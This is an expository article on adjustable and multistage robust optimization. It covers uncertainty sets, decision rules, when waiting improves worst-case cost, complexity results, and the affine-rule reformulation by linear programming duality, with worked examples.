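# Adjustable and multistage robust optimization: deciding now and deciding later under uncertainty

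## Decisions taken before and after the uncertainty is revealed

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems in which some of the numbers are unknown when the decision must be made. The modeller specifies a set of values that the unknown numbers might take, then looks for the decision that works for every value in the set and has the lowest worst-case cost. Adjustable robust optimization extends the method to problems where some decisions can wait until some of the unknown numbers are revealed. For example, a retailer who orders stock every month does not need to fix December's order in January, because eleven months of sales will be known by December. Multistage problems alternate between deciding and observing many times.

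### Linear programs with unknown data

Most of the theory starts from the linear program, which is the problem of choosing a list of numbers x so as to

minimise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b.

The list x might hold the quantities of each product that a factory makes, and c the cost of each unit. Each row of the matrix A then holds the amounts of one resource that the products use per unit, and the matching entry of b is the amount available. The entries of c, A and b are the data. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, attributes the uncertainty in them to forecasts of future values (such as next year's demand), imprecise measurement, and decisions that cannot be carried out exactly as computed. An error in carrying out a decision affects a constraint in the same way as an error in its coefficients.

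Even tiny errors in a problem's data can make a solution badly violate its constraints. PILOT4 is a scheduling problem in NETLIB, a public library of test programs, and one of its constraints has coefficients like 8.598819 that can only be estimates. Slides from a Stanford course, *Lecture 18* (2025), describe a test that Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski devised. The test solves the problem with the printed numbers, then lets each coefficient in that constraint be off by up to 0.1%. In the worst case, the solution misses the required value by about 450% of that value. With random errors within the same limits, it broke the constraint in half of 1,000 simulated cases. A different solution withstands all of these errors, and its cost is within 1% of the original optimum.

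The uncertainty set U contains all the values that the modeller assumes the data can take. A common way to build one is to write a row of coefficients as a = ā + Pz, where ā is the best guess, z is a list of deviations and P is a known matrix that turns deviations into changes in the coefficients, so one deviation can affect several coefficients. The modeller then chooses a shape for the set of possible z. Three shapes are standard, and with two deviations, z₁ and z₂, each can be drawn as a region around the origin.

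- Box: |zᵢ| ≤ ρ for every i. This is a square with sides of length 2ρ. Its corners are the cases in which both numbers go wrong by the full amount at once.
- Ellipsoid: z₁² + z₂² + … ≤ ρ². This is a disc of radius ρ, which P can stretch and tilt into an ellipse. The corners have gone: when one deviation is at its limit, the other must be zero.
- Budget set: |zᵢ| ≤ ρ for every i, and also |z₁| + |z₂| + … ≤ Γρ. The number Γ is the budget of uncertainty. With Γ = 2 the region is the whole square, with Γ = 1.5 it is an octagon (the square with its corners sliced off), and with Γ = 1 it is a diamond.

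The budget of uncertainty is based on the idea that forecasts may well be wrong in a few periods but are unlikely to be wrong in all of them (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2007, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

The shape of the uncertainty set determines how much slack a constraint needs. A constraint a·x ≤ b that must hold for every z in the set becomes ā·x + margin ≤ b, where the margin is the most the deviations can add to the left-hand side. Suppose one unit of z₁ adds 3, one unit of z₂ adds 4, and ρ = 1. The margin is then 3 + 4 = 7 for the box, √(9 + 16) = 5 for the disc, and 4, the larger of the two effects, for the budget set with Γ = 1. With a box or budget set, the problem remains a linear program, though a larger one. With an ellipsoid, it becomes a conic quadratic program, which is also computationally tractable, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show in *Robust Solutions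 of Uncertain Linear Programs*.

### The static robust problem

With the set in place, the static robust problem is to

minimise over x the maximum over u in U of c(u)·x, subject to A(u)x ≤ b(u) for every u in U.

Here u is the unknown data. Nemirovski states three assumptions behind this formulation. All decisions are made before the data are known. The decision maker is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in U. If they do, no constraint may be violated, even slightly.

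In the static problem, each constraint must hold in its own worst case, even when the worst cases cannot occur together. Suppose two shops have unknown, nonnegative demands ζ₁ and ζ₂ that total at most one unit. Their stocks x₁ and x₂ must always satisfy x₁ ≥ ζ₁ and x₂ ≥ ζ₂. Since either shop might see the whole unit of demand, a plan made in advance must stock one unit in each, for a total of two. Nemirovski notes that the answer would be the same if the demands varied independently. The link between them matters only when a decision can depend on the data.

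In radiotherapy, for example, this overprotection can lead to plans with excessively high doses, according to *Interwoven SDP in Primal-Dual Proximal Splitting Methods for Adjustable Robust Convex Optimisation* (2026), which presents adjustable models as a way to make robust planning less conservative.

### Two stages: min, max, min

A here-and-now decision must have its value before the unknown data come to light. A wait-and-see decision comes after some or all of the data are known, and may depend on them. Write x for the here-and-now decisions and y for the wait-and-see decisions. When all the data appear between the two, the adjustable robust problem is

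min over x of { c·x + max over u in U of [ min over y of q·y ] },

where y has to satisfy Tx + Wy ≤ h(u), a set of constraints that tie it to the earlier decision and to the data. Read from left to right, the formula follows the order of events. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) treats it as a game of three moves: the decision maker picks x, an adversary picks u, and the decision maker replies with y. If for some u no permissible y exists, the inner minimum counts as infinite, so a good x has to leave a way out for every u.

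Equivalently, the decision maker can choose in advance a function y(u), called a decision rule, that gives the response to every possible u, instead of waiting for u and then solving for y. In the static problem, y is a single value that must work for all u, so it is a constant decision rule. Because the adjustable problem also allows constant rules, its optimum is never worse than the static one, and Yanıkoğlu, Gorissen and den Hertog (2019) report in *A survey of adjustable robust optimization* that it is generally better.

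Modellers can get the timing of decisions wrong without noticing. Delage and Iancu (2015), in *Robust Multistage Decision Making*, illustrate this with a retailer who places one order x, at 0.5 per unit, before learning a demand d that lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Each unsold unit costs 1 to store, and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. The usual linear program adds two variables, s⁺ for the storage cost and s⁻ for the shortage cost, with s⁺ ≥ x − d and s⁻ ≥ d − x. If the modeller requires fixed values of s⁺ and s⁻ to satisfy these constraints for every d, then s⁺ must be at least x, in case demand is 0, and s⁻ must be at least 2 − x, in case demand is 2. The total cost in the model is then 0.5x + x + (2 − x) = 2 + 0.5x, so its solution is to order nothing, at a worst-case cost of 2.

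But demand cannot be 0 and 2 at once. Ordering one unit costs 0.5, and afterwards the retailer has either one unit too many or one too few, so the total cost is never above 1.5. The model does not capture this because it treats s⁺ and s⁻ as decisions, when they are bookkeeping variables whose values follow from x and d once d is known. The lecture *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* calls them analysis variables and treats them like true wait-and-see decisions, allowing both to depend on the data. A problem can therefore need the min-max-min form even if it involves only one real decision.

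### Many stages, and what each decision may use

With more stages the timeline runs x₁, observation, x₂, observation, and so on up to the last decision x_T, after which the rest of the data becomes visible and the full cost is known. For the retailer who orders every period, the worst-case problem is a nest of minimisations and maximisations:

min over x₁, max over d₁, min over x₂, max over d₂, …, min over x_T, max over d_T,

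applied to the total of ordering, storage and shortage costs. The set from which each demand comes may shrink along the way. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ each lie between 0 and 1 and that their sum is at most 1. Once the first period has brought a demand of 0.7, the second can bring no more than 0.3. Delage and Iancu compare this updating to conditioning a random variable on what one has already observed.

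Problems with many nested stages are hard to solve. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* proves that, for a wide family of combinatorial problems including the travelling salesman problem, the adjustable version with k stages is complete for level 2k − 1 of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes whose first level is NP, and each additional stage raises the problem by two levels.

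Non-anticipativity is the requirement that a decision use only the information available when it is made. If two possible histories of demand are identical through the end of period 4 and differ later, the order in period 5 must be the same in both, because the retailer cannot yet tell them apart. Without this requirement, today's order could depend on next month's sales, and the resulting plan would appear to have a low cost but be impossible to carry out.

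*Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* expresses the requirement with what it calls an information base. Decision j takes the form xⱼ = Xⱼ(Pⱼζ), where ζ is the full data, Xⱼ is the decision rule and Pⱼ is a matrix (different from the P above) that selects the part of the data the rule may use. If Pⱼ is the zero matrix, xⱼ does not depend on the data and is a here-and-now decision. If Pⱼ is the identity matrix, the rule can use all the data, which suits the analysis variables. The retailer's orders fall between these two cases, since the order in period t can depend on d₁ to d_{t−1}, or on only the earlier of these if sales figures arrive late.

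Time alone does not always determine the information base. The same lecture describes building a factory with two production facilities. Each facility needs equipment and a building, then installation, then staff training. The manager can pay to speed up each step, and would like to base that spending on the actual durations of all the jobs finished by then. However, which facility will be ready first depends on the unknown durations and on the manager's own spending, so the information behind each decision would vary with the policy, making the problem extremely complicated. The lecture therefore restricts the information each decision can use. Spending on staff training at the second facility may depend on how long it took to get the equipment, put up that building and fit it out, because those jobs always come first, but not on information from the first facility, even when it is available.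 This restriction loses some flexibility but ensures that the information base is known in advance.

### The difference from stochastic programming

Stochastic programming, the older approach, also separates early decisions from late ones, but it needs probabilities for the unknown data and usually minimises the average cost. *Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming* (Madansky, 1959) gives a small example. A factory holds 100 items and can ship them to an outlet at $1 each before it knows the demand there, which is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 120. It then meets any shortfall by buying locally at $2 an item. The average cost is lowest, at $107.50, if the factory ships 95 items.

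If we know only the range of demand and not the probabilities, the worst case is a demand of 120, however many items the factory ships. The robust choice is therefore to ship all 100 items, which costs at most $140, whereas shipping 95 could cost $145. If demand is in fact uniform, shipping 100 instead of 95 raises the average cost by 50 cents.

In many applications there is no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Nemirovski adds that constraints that need to hold only with a given probability, such as 99%, are usually computationally intractable, even when they are linear. Assuming the wrong distribution can also lead to worse decisions. Bertsimas and colleagues cite simulations of an inventory problem that compared a robust policy with one computed by dynamic programming from an assumed demand distribution. The two performed about equally well when the assumed distribution was correct,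 but when only its mean and variance were correct, the robust policy performed 10–13% better as demand became more variable. The robust approach is vulnerable to a poor choice of U, since its guarantee doesn't cover outcomes outside that set.

### Where the idea came from

The terms "here-and-now" and "wait-and-see" are older than robust optimization. Madansky used them in 1959 to describe whole problems. In a wait-and-see problem, the decision maker observed all the random data and then solved an ordinary linear program. In robust optimization, the terms describe individual decisions, and one problem can contain both kinds.

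Engineers reached the multistage worst-case problem first, in control theory. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, considered a controller that learns the state of a system at a few fixed times while a bounded disturbance acts on it. The guaranteed performance of a control law is the highest cost that any disturbance can cause, and Witsenhausen looked for the law that makes this cost lowest. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked when a controller can guarantee steering a system into a given region. They described a game in which the controller and "Nature" move in turn, each knowing all earlier moves, and solved it backwards from the end. For example, if the state is a single number that must finish between −3 and 3, and the last disturbance can shift it by up to 1, the controller has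 to aim between −2 and 2. If it can move the state by up to 2, it succeeds from any starting point between −4 and 4, and that interval becomes the target for the step before.

Accounts of robust optimization in operations research usually start with Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). Soyster let each column of the constraint matrix lie anywhere in a convex set, which in effect meant planning for the worst value of every coefficient at once. Delage and Iancu attribute the method's slow adoption to this conservatism. Little work followed for two decades. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) then defined robust solutions for general convex problems, and Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues did similar work around the same time. They replaced Soyster's simultaneous worst case with ellipsoids whose size the modeller could adjust.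 By then, faster algorithms for convex optimization had made the resulting problems practical to solve. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced the budget set in the early 2000s.

All of this work in operations research was static. In *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) let some variables be set after the data are known, and called the resulting problem the adjustable robust counterpart. They found that it is often much less conservative than the static version, but in most cases NP-hard to solve because the unknowns are now arbitrary functions of the data. They therefore allowed only affine decision rules, in which each later decision is a constant plus fixed multiples of the observed data.

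## How waiting lowers the worst-case cost, and when it gains nothing

Waiting can lower the worst-case cost when the worst cases of different constraints cannot happen together, as with the two shops in the previous section. An adjustable plan only has to respond to the data that actually appear, which are a single point of the uncertainty set.

Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*, give a small example. A company ships goods from two sources to two centres at a cost of 100 per unit, then from the centres to two stores at 200 per unit. Centre 1 can supply either store, but centre 2 can supply only store 2. Each store's demand lies between 0 and 1, and the two demands add up to at most 1.5.

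If the company fixes all shipments in advance, it must send a full unit to each store, because either store might want one, and this costs 600. If it can choose the shipments to the stores after seeing demand, it sends only the centres' stock in advance, with 1 unit going to centre 1 and half a unit to centre 2. When store 1 wants a full unit, centre 1 supplies it, and store 2 wants at most half a unit, which centre 2 has. When store 2 wants a full unit, centre 2 supplies half of it, and centre 1 supplies the other half and the half unit at most that store 1 wants. The company never ships more than 1.5 units, and its worst-case cost is 450.

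The static plan costs 600 with or without the limit on total demand. The limit would lower that cost only if it were below 1, because then neither store's demand could reach a full unit.

Linked demands don't always make waiting worthwhile. In a second version of the example, store 2's demand exceeds store 1's by between 0.5 and 0.75. Store 1's demand is then at most 0.5, so the static plan costs only 450. The adjustable plan also costs 450, because the worst-case demands, 0.5 at store 1 and 1 at store 2, can occur together.

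### An example with no limit on the gap

The gap between the two kinds of plan can be much larger. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* gives a problem with two nonnegative decisions and one unknown number ζ, which lies between 0 and some ρ below 1:

minimise x₁ subject to x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂.

Here x₁ is a here-and-now decision, while x₂ can wait until ζ is known. The first constraint is hardest to satisfy when ζ = ρ and the second when ζ = 0. A static plan must therefore satisfy both x₂ ≥ ½ρx₁ + 1 and x₁ ≥ 2x₂. Together these give x₁ ≥ ρx₁ + 2, so

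x₁ ≥ 2/(1 − ρ),

and setting x₂ = 1/(1 − ρ) achieves this value.

If x₂ can wait, the best choice is the smallest permissible value, x₂(ζ) = ½ζx₁ + 1, since a larger x₂ only makes the second constraint harder. That constraint becomes

x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)(½ζx₁ + 1) for every ζ between 0 and ρ.

The lecture shows that x₁ = 4 is always enough, because the right-hand side is then 2ζ(2 − ζ) + (2 − ζ), and neither term can exceed 2.

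The exact optimum is lower. Collecting the terms in x₁ gives

x₁ ≥ 2(2 − ζ)/(2 − 2ζ + ζ²).

With t = 2 − ζ, the right-hand side becomes 2/(t + 2/t − 2). It is largest when t + 2/t is smallest, at t = √2, where it equals 1/(√2 − 1) = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The corresponding ζ is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. If ρ is at least 2 − √2, the adjustable optimum is exactly 1 + √2. For smaller ρ, the worst case is ζ = ρ and the optimum is below 1 + √2.

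| ρ | Static optimum | Adjustable optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2.41 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 2.41 |

The gap arises because the same ζ appears in both constraints. If each constraint had its own unknown number, the first could equal ρ while the second equalled 0. Then x₁ would have to be at least 2/(1 − ρ) even if x₂ could wait.

### Bookkeeping variables

The retailer in the previous section faced the same problem, with two bookkeeping variables in place of x₂. Once these can depend on demand d, they become s⁺(d) = max(x − d, 0) and s⁻(d) = max(d − x, 0), and the worst-case cost of ordering x is

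0.5x + max(x, 2 − x).

This falls as 2 − 0.5x until the order x reaches 1, then rises as 1.5x. The one-unit order that Delage and Iancu propose, with its guarantee of 1.5, is therefore optimal.

*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) warns that two models can be equivalent when the data are certain but have different robust versions. For example, in the constraint (2 + ζ)x ≤ 1, with x ≥ 0 and ζ between −1 and 1, the worst case is ζ = 1, so x can be as large as 1/3. A modeller might rewrite the constraint as an equation, (2 + ζ)x + s = 1, where s ≥ 0 is the unused amount. If s is fixed, the equation holds for every ζ only when x = 0. If s can depend on ζ, x can again be as large as 1/3.

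Fixing a bookkeeping variable sometimes leaves no solution. Delage (2024), in *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, considers an equation that sets next month's stock equal to this month's stock plus the order minus demand. If the order and both stock levels are fixed, the equation cannot hold for two different demands.

### When waiting cannot improve the guarantee

Under constraint-wise uncertainty, the objective and each constraint have their own unknown data, which vary independently of the rest. The data u = (u₀, u₁, …, u_m) lie in U = U₀ × U₁ × … × U_m, where the objective depends only on u₀ and constraint i only on uᵢ. Waiting then does not lower the worst-case cost if the problem meets certain conditions, which many linear problems satisfy.

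This is easiest to see in problems with fixed recourse, where the coefficients multiplying the wait-and-see decisions are certain. Once the here-and-now decisions are fixed, each constraint has worst-case data that don't depend on the later response. Because the data vary independently from one constraint to another, all these worst cases can occur at once. An adjustable plan must include a response to that combination, and the same response works in every other case at no greater cost, so the decision maker can fix it in advance without raising the worst-case cost.

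Delage sets an exercise in which a company chooses among four warehouse sites and later decides how much to ship to 12 retailers. If all 12 demands can be at their worst together, the company gets no better guarantee by waiting to plan shipments until it sees demand. Waiting may improve the guarantee under a budget set that allows fewer demands to be at their worst at once.

Similarly, in the factory project described earlier, each job's duration lies in its own interval and affects a single constraint, so the worst case is that every job takes as long as it can. The manager cannot improve the worst-case guarantee by adjusting the spending along the way. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* calls planning for this case very conservative for large projects with independent durations. It suggests requiring each constraint to hold only with high probability and letting the spending depend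 on earlier durations, because independent delays can then partly cancel out.

If the unknown data multiply the wait-and-see decisions, the worst data for a constraint depend on those decisions, so this argument no longer works. The conclusion still holds for linear problems if each Uᵢ is convex and compact (closed and bounded) and the wait-and-see decisions lie in a convex compact set Y. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski published a version of this theorem in 1999, and Delage gives a proof that also covers multistage problems.

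The proof uses the minimax theorem. Suppose one player picks y to make a cost f(y, u) small and another picks u to make it large. Moving second can only help, so

max over u of min over y of f ≤ min over y of max over u of f.

The player choosing y sees u first on the left side, as in the adjustable problem, but must choose before seeing u on the right side, as in the static problem. Maurice Sion's version of the minimax theorem states that the two sides are equal if f is continuous, convex in y and concave in u, and both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact.

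The theorem doesn't apply directly, because the permissible choices of y depend on u. Delage replaces the constraints with penalties. With the here-and-now decisions fixed, and with every penalty rate λᵢ at least 0, let

L = c(u₀)·y + Σ λᵢ[aᵢ(uᵢ)·y − bᵢ(uᵢ)].

The maximum of L over λ is the cost of y if y satisfies every constraint, and infinity if it doesn't. The adjustable problem is therefore max over u, min over y, max over λ of L. Three applications of the minimax theorem turn it into the static problem:

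1. For each u, L is linear in y and in λ, so min over y and max over λ can change places. The order becomes max over λ, max over u, min over y.
2. For each λ, L is linear in y and in u, so max over u and min over y can change places. The order becomes max over λ, min over y, max over u.
3. Each uᵢ appears in only one term of L and varies independently, so the maximum over u splits into a separate maximum for each term. The result is linear in λ and convex in y, so max over λ and min over y can change places.

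The decision maker now chooses y first, and each constraint must hold for its own worst uᵢ, which is the static problem. Step 3 would fail if constraints shared data, because the maximum over u would no longer split into a separate maximum for each constraint. It would also generally be convex in λ, while the minimax theorem requires it to be concave.

The proof assumes the decision maker sees all the data before choosing y. If full information brings no improvement, partial information can't either, so the result holds for any number of stages.

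### When only the objective is uncertain

When only the costs are uncertain, the uncertainty is constraint-wise because no constraint contains unknown data. The theorem then follows from a single application of the minimax theorem.

Suppose a buyer needs one unit of a product and can split the order between two suppliers. Supplier A charges 5 + 10z per unit and supplier B charges 15 − 10z, where z is an unknown number between 0 and 1. A buyer who waits to see the prices can choose the cheaper supplier and pays at most 10, when z = ½. A buyer who commits in advance to half a unit from each always pays exactly 10, so waiting does not lower the worst-case cost.

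Both convexity conditions matter here. If the buyer must place the whole order with one supplier, the set of decisions is no longer convex. The worst-case price is then 15 if the buyer commits in advance and 10 if the buyer waits. If the order can be split but z can only be 0 or 1, the uncertainty set is not convex. One supplier always charges 5, so the worst-case price is 5 if the buyer waits and 10 if the buyer commits in advance.

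The uncertainty set in this last case has two points, and adding the values between them does not change the static plan. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) proves more generally that replacing a constraint's uncertainty set with its convex hull leaves the static solutions unchanged. If the decision maker can wait, however, the added points may include a new worst case.

### Nonlinear problems and partly shared data

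In *When are static and adjustable robust optimization problems with constraint-wise uncertainty equivalent?*, Marandi and den Hertog (2017) extend the theorem to nonlinear problems. The objective and constraints must be convex in the wait-and-see decisions and concave in the unknown data, and no equation may contain unknown data. The sets must again be convex and compact. With fixed recourse, the uncertainty set only needs to be compact.

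Their proof shows how an adversary can choose one realization that defeats every response. If no fixed response guarantees a given cost, each response fails at some value of some constraint's data. Because the set of responses is compact, finitely many of these values rule out all of them. The adversary takes a suitable weighted average of the values within each constraint's data and combines the averages into one realization. This realization belongs to the uncertainty set because the data vary independently across constraints. No response achieves the cost there, so waiting can't achieve it either.

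For example, suppose an investor must choose investments over several periods when the assets' average returns and covariances are uncertain. If these appear only in the objective and the other conditions hold, the investor can fix the plan in advance without weakening the guarantee. Marandi and den Hertog point out that the static problem is easier to solve and that preparations can begin as soon as it is solved.

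In many problems, some data appear in several constraints and some in only one. Marandi and den Hertog prove that, under similar conditions, an optimal decision rule exists that uses only the shared data. This can make the problem considerably smaller. An affine rule for n decisions and l unknown numbers has n(l + 1) coefficients. If the unshared data do not multiply the wait-and-see decisions, every coefficient on those data can be set to zero.

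Constraint-wise uncertainty is sufficient but not necessary for a zero gap, as the second supply-chain example shows. *Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* (2021) gives the exact condition for linear problems in which every decision can wait, recourse is fixed, and the uncertainty set has flat faces. The gap is zero if and only if the dual of the static problem has an optimal solution for which a single realization is the worst case for the objective and for all the constraints that this solution identifies as determining the static optimum. A mixed-integer program can check this condition.

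### How much worse a static plan can be

The shape of the uncertainty set can limit the loss from planning in advance. Suppose the unknown data are nonnegative demands and any plan can be scaled up, so that twice the cost covers twice the demand. The limit then depends on how far the smallest box that contains the set, with one corner at zero, must shrink towards zero to fit inside the set. (If a demand is in the set, every smaller demand counts as being in it too.) In the first supply-chain example, the box is a square with sides of length 1, and it fits once its sides shrink to 3/4, since 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

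An adjustable plan for the uncertainty set also handles the shrunken box, so scaling the plan up by 4/3 makes it handle the full box. By the constraint-wise theorem, a static plan can handle the full box at the same cost as the scaled plan. The static cost is therefore at most 4/3 times the adjustable cost. In this example the ratio is exactly 4/3, since the static plan costs 600 and the adjustable plan costs 450.

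Bertsimas, Na and colleagues prove that with m uncertain constraints and a convex set, the box never has to shrink to less than 1/m of its size. This holds because the set contains m points, each with one demand at its maximum and the others at zero, and therefore also contains their average. So a static plan costs at most m times as much as an adjustable one. The supply-chain example reaches this limit when total demand is at most 1 and every shipment costs 1 per unit, since the static plan then costs 4 and the adjustable plan costs 2. *A Tractable Approach for designing Piecewise Affine Policies in Two-stage Adjustable Robust Optimization* (2018) likewise reports that the loss can grow in proportion to m for general convex sets.

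*Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* gives limits for particular shapes, with n unknown numbers whose increases can only tighten the constraints or raise the cost:

- If the numbers are nonnegative and the set is convex, the static cost is at most n times the adjustable cost. A simplex, where the only other restriction is on the total, can reach this limit.
- If the set is an ellipsoid centred at zero, with its axes along the coordinate directions, the limit is √n.
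- If it is a budget set in which each number lies between −1 and 1 and their absolute values add up to at most Γ, the limit is n/Γ.

For 100 unknown numbers and Γ = 20, these limits are 100, 10 and 5. Moving the ellipsoid away from zero lowers its limit to (λ + 1)/(λ + 1/√n), where λ is the ratio of each number's central value to its largest deviation. With 100 numbers and λ = 1, demands range from zero to twice their central values, and a static plan costs at most 1.82 times as much as an adjustable one.

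More generally, when demands are nonnegative, their uncertainty set is symmetric and plans can be scaled up, fixing the plan in advance at most doubles the worst-case cost. No demand can exceed twice its central value, so doubling the plan for the central values covers every case. The survey by Bertsimas and colleagues describes a related result for two-stage stochastic problems with uncertain right-hand sides. If the uncertainty set and the probability distribution are both symmetric, the average cost of a static robust solution is at most twice that of the best fully adaptable solution.

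None of these limits applies to the two-variable example, where ζ multiplies both decisions. It has only one unknown number, yet the ratio of the static to the adjustable optimum grows without bound as ρ approaches 1.

### Equal guarantees with different averages

A zero gap means only that the worst-case costs are equal. The buyer who orders half a unit from each supplier always pays 10, while the buyer who waits pays 10 only if z = ½, and pays 5 if z is 0 or 1. If z is uniformly distributed, the buyer who waits pays 7.5 on average, which is 25% less.

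Both policies are optimal for the adjustable problem, since both guarantee a cost of at most 10. A solver that minimises only the worst-case cost may therefore return the policy that always buys half from each supplier, even though buying from the cheaper one is never worse and nearly always better. Marandi and den Hertog likewise caution about their theorem that when a static solution is optimal for the adjustable problem, another optimal solution may perform better on average.

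A stricter standard rules out such wasteful policies. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) studies worst-case optimal policies for which no other policy does at least as well in every realization and better in some. Buying from the cheaper supplier meets this standard, but splitting the order in advance does not.

Regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan that could have been chosen had the data been known. When every decision can wait, the worst-case regret of any fixed plan is at least the gap between the static and adjustable optima, because a fixed plan costs at least the static optimum in its worst case, while someone who knew the data would pay at most the adjustable optimum. Regret can also be much larger than the gap. For the buyer who splits the order, the gap is zero, but the regret is 5 whenever one supplier turns out to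 charge 5.

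## Affine decision rules and how they are computed

Adjustable plans are hard to compute because the unknowns are functions. A static plan for 24 orders consists of 24 numbers, while an adjustable plan gives each order as a function of all the sales seen so far. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* points out that it isn't clear how a computer should store a general function of many variables. One could limit the search to a flexible family of formulas, but such families quickly become too large. For example, a polynomial of degree 10 in 20 variables has about 30 million coefficients.

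Dynamic programming starts from the last period and works backwards, finding the best action in every situation that could arise. The number of situations makes this difficult. As Delage and Iancu explain, the possible demands in a period generally depend on all the earlier ones, so the situation before the 24th order consists of the current stock and 23 past demands. If each of these 24 numbers could take ten values, there would be 10²⁴ situations. Some uncertainty sets lead to far fewer situations. When demands vary independently, only the stock level matters, and with a budget set the decision maker also needs to know how much of the budget past deviations have used.

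### Why the problem is NP-hard

Delage and Iancu prove that the adjustable problem is NP-hard even when the constraints are linear, the uncertainty set is a box and the decision maker sees all the data before acting. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. They prove this by translating one of those problems, 3-SAT, into an adjustable problem.

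A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

- Each logical variable becomes an unknown number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
- Each clause i becomes a wait-and-see decision yᵢ with three constraints. For "A or B or not C" they are yᵢ ≥ u_A, yᵢ ≥ u_B and yᵢ ≥ 1 − u_C.
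- The cost is the sum of yᵢ − 1 over all clauses.

Once the data are known, the best response sets each yᵢ to the largest of its three lower limits, which is never above 1. The worst-case cost is therefore at most 0. It equals 0 only if some values of the data make every yᵢ equal to 1, which means every clause contains a term equal to 1. Setting those terms to true satisfies all the clauses, and any variable with a value strictly between 0 and 1 can be either true or false. So the worst-case cost is 0 if all the clauses can be true together, and negative otherwise.

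The hard part of this problem is finding the worst data, since there is no here-and-now decision and the best response to any given data is obvious. Each yᵢ is the maximum of several affine functions, so the total cost is convex in the data and is highest at one of the box's 2ᵐ corners, where m is the number of logical variables. The yᵢ resemble the retailer's storage and shortage costs, so even computing the guarantee of a plan already chosen can be intractable.

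Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* lists only two general classes of linear problem that are easy to solve exactly. In the first, uncertainty is constraint-wise, and a static plan is already optimal under mild conditions. The second has fixed recourse, an uncertainty set that is the convex hull of a short list of scenarios, and decisions that each use either all the data or none. The solver then finds one response for each scenario. If the actual data are a mixture of 30% of one scenario and 70% of another, the decision maker mixes the two responses in the same proportions. This is exact, but a box of 24 demands would need a separate response for each of its nearly 17 million corners.

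### The form of the rule

The affine decision rules that Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed have the form

y(u) = z + Vu,

where z is a list of constants and V is a matrix of coefficients. The unknowns are now the numbers in z and V. The solver chooses these before any data arrive, and the decision maker later puts the observed data into the formula to find out what to do.

Non-anticipativity becomes a pattern of zeros in V. If uₜ is the demand in period t and the retailer orders before seeing it, the rules for four orders look like this:

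| Order | Constant | Coefficient of u₁ | Coefficient of u₂ | Coefficient of u₃ | Coefficient of u₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | z₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | z₂ | V₂₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | z₃ | V₃₁ | V₃₂ | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | z₄ | V₄₁ | V₄₂ | V₄₃ | 0 |

If sales figures arrive one period late, V₂₁, V₃₂ and V₄₃ are also zero. Rows for bookkeeping variables don't need any zeros. Without this delay, the table for 24 orders contains 24 constants and 276 free coefficients.

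### Reducing infinitely many constraints to finitely many

Consider a constraint a·y ≤ b, which the wait-and-see decisions must satisfy for every u in the uncertainty set. Substituting the rule gives

a·z + (V′a)·u ≤ b for every u in U,

where V′ is V with its rows and columns exchanged. With fixed recourse, a is a list of known numbers, so the left-hand side is affine in u, and the coefficients of u are linear in the unknown matrix V. This is the same kind of constraint as in a static robust problem.

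The right-hand side and the coefficients of here-and-now decisions may also be uncertain. Each adds terms that are affine in u. These terms only change the numbers multiplying u, so the formulas below leave them out.

Suppose the uncertainty set is bounded and consists of all u with Du ≤ d, as a box or a budget set does. Linear programming duality then removes the phrase "for every u" in four steps:

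1. The constraint holds for every u if and only if a·z plus the maximum of (V′a)·u over the set is at most b.
2. Choose a weight λⱼ ≥ 0 for each inequality in Du ≤ d, so that the weighted sum of their left-hand sides is exactly (V′a)·u. In symbols, D′λ = V′a. Adding up the inequalities with these weights shows that (V′a)·u ≤ d·λ for every u in the set.
3. Each such λ therefore gives an upper bound on the maximum in step 1. The duality theorem states that the lowest of these bounds is equal to the maximum.
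4. The original constraint is therefore equivalent to the existence of a λ with

a·z + d·λ ≤ b, D′λ = V′a, λ ≥ 0.

These conditions are linear in z, V and λ, so the solver can choose all three together. Any λ that meets the conditions proves that the constraint holds throughout the set, so the solver doesn't have to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. To minimise the worst-case cost, the solver minimises a number τ, subject to the constraint that the cost is at most τ for every u. This constraint is handled in the same way as the others.

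Suppose there are n wait-and-see decisions, l unknown numbers, m constraints (including the one on cost) and k inequalities describing the uncertainty set. The linear program then has at most n(l + 1) coefficients and mk weights, and the weights appear in m inequalities and ml equations. These counts grow in proportion to products of the original sizes, whereas the number of corners of a box doubles with each extra unknown.

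If the set is an ellipsoid, the maximum in step 1 contains a square root, and the result is a conic quadratic program, as in the static case.

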